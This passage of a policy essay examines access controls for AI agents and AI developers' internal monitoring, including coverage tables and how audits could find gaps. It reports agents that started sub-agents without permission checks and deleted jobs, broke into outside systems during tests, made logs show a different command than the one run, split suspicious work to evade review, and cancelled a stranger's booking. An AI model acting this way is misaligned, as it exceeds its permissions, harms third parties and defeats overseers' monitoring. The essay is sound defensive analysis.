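Periodic review needs more redesign. A reviewer could check records of which permissions the account has used, then temporarily disable the others to see whether anything fails. ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications* recommended in 2018 that companies review high-risk access more often than low-risk access. For agents, a list of permissions is also too narrow a starting point. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider must first inventory an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.

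Salomon and colleagues would also require proof that a repair worked. After restricting an agent, the company would repeat the test on every affected configuration and confirm that the system blocks the dangerous action. If the company accepted the risk instead, it would name a person responsible and set a date to reconsider. A failed attempt to delete a test table is much better evidence of a working repair than a manager's signature, though such tests cover only the actions somebody thought to try.

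Two-person approval also needs changes. The approver should not take instructions from the agent making the request, and should have access to the facts, not only the agent's description of them. Human approval is best kept for actions that are hard to reverse.

Dismissal and personal liability lose most of their effect when applied to agents. An employee who might lose their job for deleting a customer's data has a reason to check the command twice, but an agent has no salary or career to protect. A company can stop using an agent, and a developer can retrain the model, but neither prospect makes the agent careful beforehand. Dismissal and liability can still influence the agent's owner, but an owner who is responsible for 500 agents and cannot follow what they do would be in the position Elish describes, taking the blame without much control.

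The difficulty of adapting controls to agents only partly explains why organisations don't apply them. Expiry dates and narrower permissions could have limited the harm at Microsoft and PocketOS, and neither requires a new theory of agents.

The argument is stronger for agents that work together. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts ranked permission frameworks for agents third among priorities in AI security. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that could profit from such frameworks. The paper also says that cost and limited organisational capacity can delay the adoption of existing fixes, which is the more relevant problem for controls that need no redesign.

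### Rules and audits

A rule that makes a company produce records may not make it apply the control, and applying the control may not reduce losses. For example, Baumer and colleagues report that some organisations review employees' access every quarter when the rules require only one review a year, because they expect some reviews to fail for lack of participation. The extra reviews make the company more likely to pass its audit, but managers who already resent the task now have to do it four times a year.

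The payment-card standard has explicitly covered machine accounts since version 4.0, published in 2022. It requires companies to review these accounts, change their passwords and apply least privilege to them. It also bars companies from writing a password into a script if a person could use the same account to log in. Because the standard requires the controls themselves, an assessor can search the scripts instead of accepting a signed statement.

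Evidence that the standard reduces losses is older and less specific. In 2015 Verizon, which investigates card-data breaches, reported that none of the breached companies it had examined over ten years had been fully compliant when they were breached. It also found that four in five companies failed an assessment between their annual audits. If compliance made no difference, about a fifth of the breached companies should have been compliant, so finding none suggests that compliance helps. But investigators look harder for faults after a breach than assessors do before one. The figures also predate the rules on machine accounts.

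Financial-reporting audits also cover some machine accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires US listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting, and requires larger companies to have an outside auditor examine those controls. These reviews cover a billing program that can alter financial records, but may not cover a chatbot that can read every customer's e-mail.

Some evidence suggests that these audits lead companies to repair weak controls. Weili Ge, Allison Koester and Sarah McVay estimated in 2017 that exempting smaller companies from the auditor's examination saved them $388 million in fees over eight years, but cost them $719 million in lower earnings because they left weak controls unrepaired. The estimate depends on predicting which companies had weaknesses they did not report. It also covers financial controls in general, so it does not measure how much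 reviews of machine accounts contribute.

NIST's work on agent identity is at a much earlier stage. The February 2026 draft by Booth and colleagues received more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). According to Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*, the project aims to produce a practical guide based on a demonstration with commercially available products. Such a guide could reduce the cost of applying controls, especially for companies that do not know where to start, but nobody would have to follow it unless a regulator, customer or insurer made it a condition. In the European Union, Nannini and colleagues found that the AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents by early 2026.

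### Disclosure and insurance

Breach-notification laws let a company choose its own controls but require it to tell people when it has exposed their data. California's law took effect in 2003, and other US states followed at different times, so researchers could compare states with and without such a law. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti reported in 2011 that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%.

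This is evidence of less harm, not just more notices, but the effect is modest and its cause is uncertain. Companies may have improved their security to avoid embarrassment, or people who received a notice may have protected themselves by watching their accounts. Typical notification laws also cover only personal data, so they would not make a company disclose that an agent had deleted a database of car designs or that a program had lost money through faulty trades.

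Insurers can set conditions before anything goes wrong. In 2022 Travelers went to court to cancel a policy held by International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The manufacturer had stated that it used multi-factor login for administrator access, but Travelers said it protected only the firewall this way. The two sides agreed to cancel the policy. The dispute was, in effect, about how widely the manufacturer had applied a control it already had.

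The case gives other policyholders a reason to answer accurately, which they could do by extending the control or by admitting that it is incomplete. A 2023 study by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan is more informative about losses because it compared companies' answers to security questionnaires with their insurance claims. It found that multi-factor login helped only when companies used it for all remote access, administrators' accounts and sensitive data. Companies that did so were 1.4 times less likely to suffer a successful attack, but they were probably more careful in other ways too, so multi-factor login may not explain the whole difference.

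Insurers can do less to protect machine accounts if they ask companies mainly about multi-factor login, which a nightly script cannot use. They could instead ask what share of machine accounts has an owner, or how old the oldest working key is. A company can check the key's age against its records more easily than it can judge whether its access management is "adequate".

### Defaults and automatic expiry

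Turning controls on by default avoids having to persuade each company separately. In 2019 Microsoft began turning on basic protections, including multi-factor login, for new customers of its identity service. In 2022 it reported that organisations with these defaults had 80% fewer compromised accounts than its customers as a whole. The figure measures actual compromises, but the two groups differ. Organisations that keep the defaults may be smaller, newer or less attractive to attackers, which may explain some of the gap.

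These defaults seem far more effective than the preselected answers in Baumer's experiment. The students still had to make 160 decisions, whereas a protection that is already on works without anyone having to decide. But a default for new accounts does not protect old ones, such as Microsoft's test tenant. Salesforce's compulsory limits and Railway's deletion delay covered existing customers too.

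Automatic expiry goes further by ending access unless somebody renews it. In an ordinary review, access continues if the reviewer is careless or never replies. If a thief copies a key at a random point in its 90-day life, the key works for another 45 days on average, compared with about six months for a key that lasts a year.

The certificates that identify websites show why a company might not want to rely on people to replace credentials. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a software flaw that could expose the secret keys behind these certificates. Liang Zhang and colleagues found that three weeks later, website owners had not replaced 73% of the vulnerable certificates and had not cancelled 87%. The industry body for certificates has since voted to cut their maximum life from 398 days to 200 in March 2026, 100 in 2027 and 47 in 2029. Renewing by hand every few weeks is impractical,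 so the rule gives website owners a strong reason to automate. This should get many more certificates replaced than asking owners to act after each leak, although that would not show that thefts had fallen.

Expiry also causes failures. In December 2018, an expired certificate in Ericsson's equipment left millions of O2's mobile customers in Britain without data services for much of a day. At Equifax, an expired certificate stopped a security device from inspecting encrypted traffic, so the company did not notice the 2017 data theft until staff replaced the certificate.

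A company can reduce these risks by warning the account's owner before the expiry date, then disabling the account for a week before deleting it. If a quarterly report fails during that week, an administrator can restore the account in minutes and record what it is for. A program that runs only once a year may need a longer wait. For an account that controls a safety or monitoring system, the company should have a tested replacement ready before the old credential expires.

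## What follows for safety practice at AI developers

AI developers rely heavily on their own agents. By August 2026 Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that Anthropic merged into its live software, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Agents with that much access may be able to change the software that monitors them, so a gap in a developer's controls can hide other gaps.

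### How developers control their own agents

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) describes a generic developer, reconstructed from public documents that include the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. At this composite company, a person ordinarily reviews agent-written code before it joins the main codebase. Agents can run certain pre-approved commands, but a person usually has to approve any others. Automated monitors search records of agents' work for misconduct and pass some cases to people. A real developer may do more or less than this.

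The monitoring has a 30-minute delay. An agent that acts every ten seconds would take 180 actions in that time, and the agent at PocketOS deleted a database in nine seconds. The checks also skip some categories of code. Because reviewers judge each change separately, they could approve ten small additions to the list of permitted commands without noticing how much the additions allow together.

The public documents contain much less about who is in charge. Carlucci and colleagues found nobody named as responsible for maintaining access policies, reporting incidents, or pausing and restricting agents. One role could temporarily expand a model's use before an audit, but no role had a matching power to reduce it. Developers may have assigned these duties internally without publishing the details.

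Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on monitoring. Its February 2026 risk report listed checks on proposed code changes and on internal use of its coding agent. In April, the company wrote that it hoped to "improve the coverage of internal monitoring". Its August report gave the share of each kind of internal traffic that its monitors check. The security blog rud.is summarises these shares in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The last two columns below show what the shares would mean if the monitors picked actions independently and at random.

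| Internal traffic | Share checked | Chance of checking at least one of 10 harmful actions | Chance of checking at least one of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | All | 100% | 100% |
| High-impact actions by common coding agents | 25% | 94% | Nearly 100% |
| Output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | 0.2% | 2% | 18% |
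| Everything else | 0.02% | 0.2% | 2% |

Sampling can catch an agent that misbehaves for hours, but it will nearly always miss a single bad command in the less closely watched traffic. The monitors also check activity after it has happened, and they may fail to recognise harm in what they check. They refer about 50 cases a week to researchers for manual review.

By comparison, OpenAI appears to monitor almost all traffic from its internal coding agents. IT Brief UK reports that less than 0.1% goes unmonitored, mainly in custom or local setups. The monitor has access to the whole conversation, including the model's reasoning and the results of its commands. But this figure covers only coding agents, and OpenAI did not apply the same monitoring to the tests in which its agents broke into Hugging Face. A developer's coverage figure can therefore be high even when it excludes more dangerous activity.

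### Gaps that Anthropic disclosed

The August report also described an accident inside Anthropic. According to rud.is, an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources, and Anthropic did not log that employee's AI use. Outdated instructions led the agent to start sub-agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many computing jobs. Staff discovered the unmonitored agents only because of the deletion.

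Anthropic believes the sub-agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to check this against. It has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping permission checks. Its after-the-fact monitoring still does not cover every employee or all use of sensitive clusters.

A second gap lasted much longer. Anthropic has filters that block help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 it did not run them on traffic from people hired by outside vendors to give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* calls this the most serious disclosure in the report. About 50,000 people had unfiltered access, and only the vendors had vetted them. When Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept, it flagged 62 that were not deliberate safety tests and found no evidence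 of worrying misuse.

This control covered people's use of a model, not an agent's access, but it clearly shows a company leaving one group out of a control it applied elsewhere. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged. Likewise, the unlogged agents left no evidence except the damage. A company that waits for alerts will not find gaps like these, because the missing control is what would have produced the alerts.

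Outsiders have found similar problems by looking for them. An employee of the evaluation organisation METR spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring in early 2026 and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed. URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), which summarises METR's wider study, lists "simple coverage gaps" among that study's results, including agent traffic outside Anthropic's own coding tool.

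### The Cathedral intrusion

The security startup Cathedral disclosed on 26 October 2026 that its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the agents got in through other companies' software for administration, sales, personnel and IT. According to Cathedral's draft report, the agents reached pay details, job offers, meeting transcripts and internal messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

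Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of systems but said it never reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. Anthropic also said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Tangermann (2026), in *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, adds Anthropic's claim that Cathedral first spent days failing to break into Anthropic's own software. The two timelines are compatible if Cathedral's 12 hours cover only the later, successful attempt.

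The companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Chowdhary describes the exercise as part of Anthropic's authorised programme for outside researchers. But Anthropic says Cathedral overstated the danger to national security and did not disclose all of its testing. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum.

Each side benefits if people believe its version. Cathedral was only months old, but investors already valued it at $1.4 billion and at least three federal agencies had hired it, so a dramatic result was good publicity. Anthropic would prefer people to see the intrusion as minor.

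Neither company has named the software or the flaws, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic had a control that it failed to extend to these systems. Anthropic applies strict controls to its model weights. Rud.is lists ten, including two-person approval for access and hourly logins for powerful cloud accounts. Cathedral did not reach the weights, which is consistent with those controls working but doesn't prove it, because Cathedral may not have tried.

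Like Drift's customers, Anthropic depended on its suppliers' security. After the incidents in its own tests, it promised "more rigorous assurance work with the vendors we rely on" (quoted in Capacity). Less than three months later, Cathedral's agents got in through suppliers' software. If Anthropic had checked only the suppliers involved in testing, it would have made the same mistake as Knight in 2011, when the firm repaired one trading desk after an accident and did not examine its other systems.

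### Which pressures are stronger and which are weaker

Competition gives AI developers a strong reason not to let controls slow their work. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" but was not slowing development broadly. The more of a company's research its agents do, the more work is delayed whenever they wait for approval. Despite this pressure, Anthropic had no plans to release its most capable model, and OpenAI held back its largest training run after the Hugging Face incident.

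Staff at AI developers build the systems they use, so they know how to turn off a permission check and may feel qualified to judge when it is unnecessary. Shared expertise can also blur responsibility. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi recalls Elon Musk's remark that his company xAI has no safety department because everyone there is responsible for safety, and objects that a company needs both a safety department and careful engineers. Research on diffusion of responsibility supports that objection.

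The harm from a developer's mistakes often falls on outsiders, as when the tests reached other organisations' systems. Economists call this an externality, and more careful management will not remove it. Gekker and colleagues accept that some worthwhile security measures are ones "individual companies cannot justify commercially", and recommend public investment in them.

Other conditions make neglect less likely at AI developers than elsewhere. They have the expertise to build new monitors quickly, and they know what agents can do. Politicians and journalists also watch them closely. In a follow-up letter, the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, told Anthropic that it had not fully answered which models, period and types of test its search of 141,006 runs covered. The office also asked whether Anthropic could affirm that the three incidents it had found were the only ones, when there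 was in fact a fourth.

Some developers disclose more than they have to. When Anthropic published its first three incidents, it encouraged other laboratories to search their own test records. Thezvi, initially sceptical of Anthropic's risk reports, now praises the company for revealing alarming facts voluntarily. But disclosure can make a company look worse than rivals that disclose less. Much of the public evidence concerns Anthropic partly because Anthropic published it, so the lack of similar evidence about other developers does not mean they have fewer gaps.

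### Four practices and what they cost

Every agent credential should have a named owner and an expiry date. In April 2026, contractors at Anthropic's data vendors exploited a software flaw to get an API key, which let them use an unreleased model for about two weeks. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. If the key had expired after a day, the contractors would have had to exploit the flaw again each day, which would have given Anthropic more chances to notice. Sub-agents should have the same owner as the agent that started them and lose access when it does.

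Suppose a developer has 10,000 long-lived agent credentials, and an owner spends ten minutes each quarter deciding whether to renew each one. That takes about 1,670 hours a quarter, which costs $167,000 at $100 an hour. Issuing a credential automatically when a task starts and cancelling it when the task ends would avoid most of this work. However, a credential may still expire during a long task and waste days of computing.

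Testers should check isolation before every run. A short program inside the test environment can try to reach outside addresses and stop the run from starting if it reaches one. Such a check would probably have caught Anthropic's open connection. At 30 seconds each, checking all 141,006 runs that Anthropic searched would have taken about 1,175 hours of machine time, and staff would have had to act only when a check failed.

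The check would not have been enough at OpenAI, where the agents exploited an unknown flaw in a service that was supposed to have limited internet access. Disconnecting the test machines from all outside networks would have protected them better. Harpreet Sidhu of the consultancy Accenture says in CRN's *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack* that this "now kind of isn't optional anymore", but CRN notes that Anthropic did not commit to it. With full disconnection, staff must copy in every program an agent needs, and the test becomes less realistic.

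Published coverage figures would let outsiders see how far a developer has applied its controls. Useful figures include the share of agents' activity the company logs, the share it checks, how soon it checks, and which activity it excluded from the total. OpenAI's "less than 0.1%" would have been much more informative if OpenAI had also said which kinds of activity it excluded.

Publishing such figures could help an attacker, or a model later trained on them, find an unmonitored route. Anthropic withheld some weaknesses from its public report to keep them out of search engines and training data. A reasonable compromise is to publish totals and give an auditor the details of each gap.

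The fourth practice is to give on-call staff the authority to stop work when they see an anomaly, without a manager's consent and without a penalty if the alarm proves false. Carlucci and colleagues could not find anyone who had been assigned this power to restrict agents. Stopping is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, where *p* is the chance that the alarm is real, *H* is the loss that stopping would then prevent, and *C* is the loss caused by the stop itself.

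If halting a whole cluster costs $50,000 and one alarm in 50 is real, halting at every alarm is worth the cost when each real alarm would otherwise lead to an average loss of more than $2.5 million. If staff can pause only the suspicious run for $2,000, the threshold falls to $100,000. It is therefore worth building a way to stop runs individually. The loss should include harm to other organisations, which a developer will leave out if it looks only at its own accounts.

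### What outside audits must examine

New laws and voluntary commitments will soon bring more outsiders into these companies. Carlucci and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires developers to publish safety frameworks that assess catastrophic risks, including loss of control. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes an Illinois law signed in July 2026 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. On 3 December, Reuters reported the latest White House deadlines, which put into effect a voluntary accord that companies signed in September.

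| Measure | Main requirements | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers, report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois' SB 315 | Undergo an annual independent audit | In force from the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
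| White House accord (voluntary) | Form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor | By 31 December 2026 |
| White House accord (voluntary) | Minimum standards for internal controls | By 31 January 2027 |

Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX must hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so the early contracts may let the companies decide what the auditors examine. An auditor who agrees only to confirm that the published controls exist will repeat the mistake of Knight's compliance department, which listed controls without evaluating them.

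A company can publish a framework without following it, and incident reports begin only after something has gone wrong. The contractors' missing filters caused no known harm, so a rule on reporting critical incidents might never have revealed them. To find such a gap, an auditor needs a list of systems that does not come from the team responsible for monitoring them. Computing bills, network records and lists of issued credentials show where agents are active. The auditor can compare these with the monitoring records and ask about any agents missing from the monitoring records.

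Next, the auditor should use a sample of accounts and test environments to try to reach the internet, delete a harmless file and start a sub-agent without permission checks. The auditor should also trace a random sample of past alerts to find out who received each one, what that person knew and whether they had the power to stop the work. At OpenAI, tracing alerts would have tested whether the staff who saw the agents' message board could get the information to the people running the response.

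Auditors also need to see information that is withheld from the public. For its pilot risk report, Anthropic (2025) gave METR all the text it had removed from the public version and asked whether the removals were appropriate. For METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic also supplied an internal review and unpublished monitoring results. This is good access, but reviewers who see only documents the company selected may not learn of a system that those documents don't mention. According to thezvi, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which oversees the company, had the authority to request an outside review of the August 2026 report but did not.

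Auditors will find it difficult to be independent in such a small field. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked audit methods for AI companies seventh in importance among security priorities. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells such audits and built the misconfigured environment in Anthropic's tests. The paper discloses that Irregular could profit from its recommendations, and the research institute RAND had independent reviewers check it for bias. An audit firm should make similar disclosures, and should not audit test environments it built.

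### Whether ordinary controls can hold capable models

All this work could distract developers from the harder problem that models may learn to defeat ordinary controls. Lu and Bengio report that OpenAI's agents developed a way to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried it on a small scale. IT Brief UK describes a coding agent that split suspicious work into smaller steps so that none looked wrong by itself. A company that trusts its logs and reviews each step separately could have excellent coverage and still miss such an agent.

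High coverage could do harm if managers found it reassuring enough to give agents more power. Achieving it also takes engineers' time, some of which could go into research on why models evade controls. Present defences are also limited. Anthropic says its weight security is not designed to stop sophisticated insiders or the most capable state hackers, a standard it says no leading developer meets. A future model with those hackers' skills and an insider's access would be beyond what such defences are meant to handle.

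But many of the failures so far needed no such skill. Lu and Bengio describe an Australian who asked an agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class. The agent found that the booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation, and removed the person at the front of the list. It could not restore that person's place. An ordinary permission check would have stopped the cancellation, whatever the agent's values. Similarly, Anthropic's sub-agent could not have deleted other people's jobs if its account had lacked permission.

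Developers can also make ordinary controls harder to defeat. Lu and Bengio propose sending copies of an agent's commands and network traffic through a one-way channel to a monitor that the agent cannot reach. If the agent falsifies its own log, the monitor can compare that log with the copy. The monitor still has to interpret the copied data, and for now models' written reasoning helps with that. According to URIBurner's summary, agents relied on such reasoning for their most complex tasks, and without it they performed about one and a half to two years behind. That advantage may shrink as models improve.

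Research on models' motives needs these records too. Anthropic cannot establish whether its sub-agent made an honest mistake, because nobody logged what it did. A developer that neglects logging to focus on alignment will have less evidence about how its models behave in real work.

The objection is right that ordinary controls will not be enough for every future model, and at some point extra coverage will be worth less than other safety research. A developer that already monitors every agent with access to sensitive systems could reasonably check its low-risk agents only occasionally. By its own account, Anthropic had not yet reached that point in August 2026.
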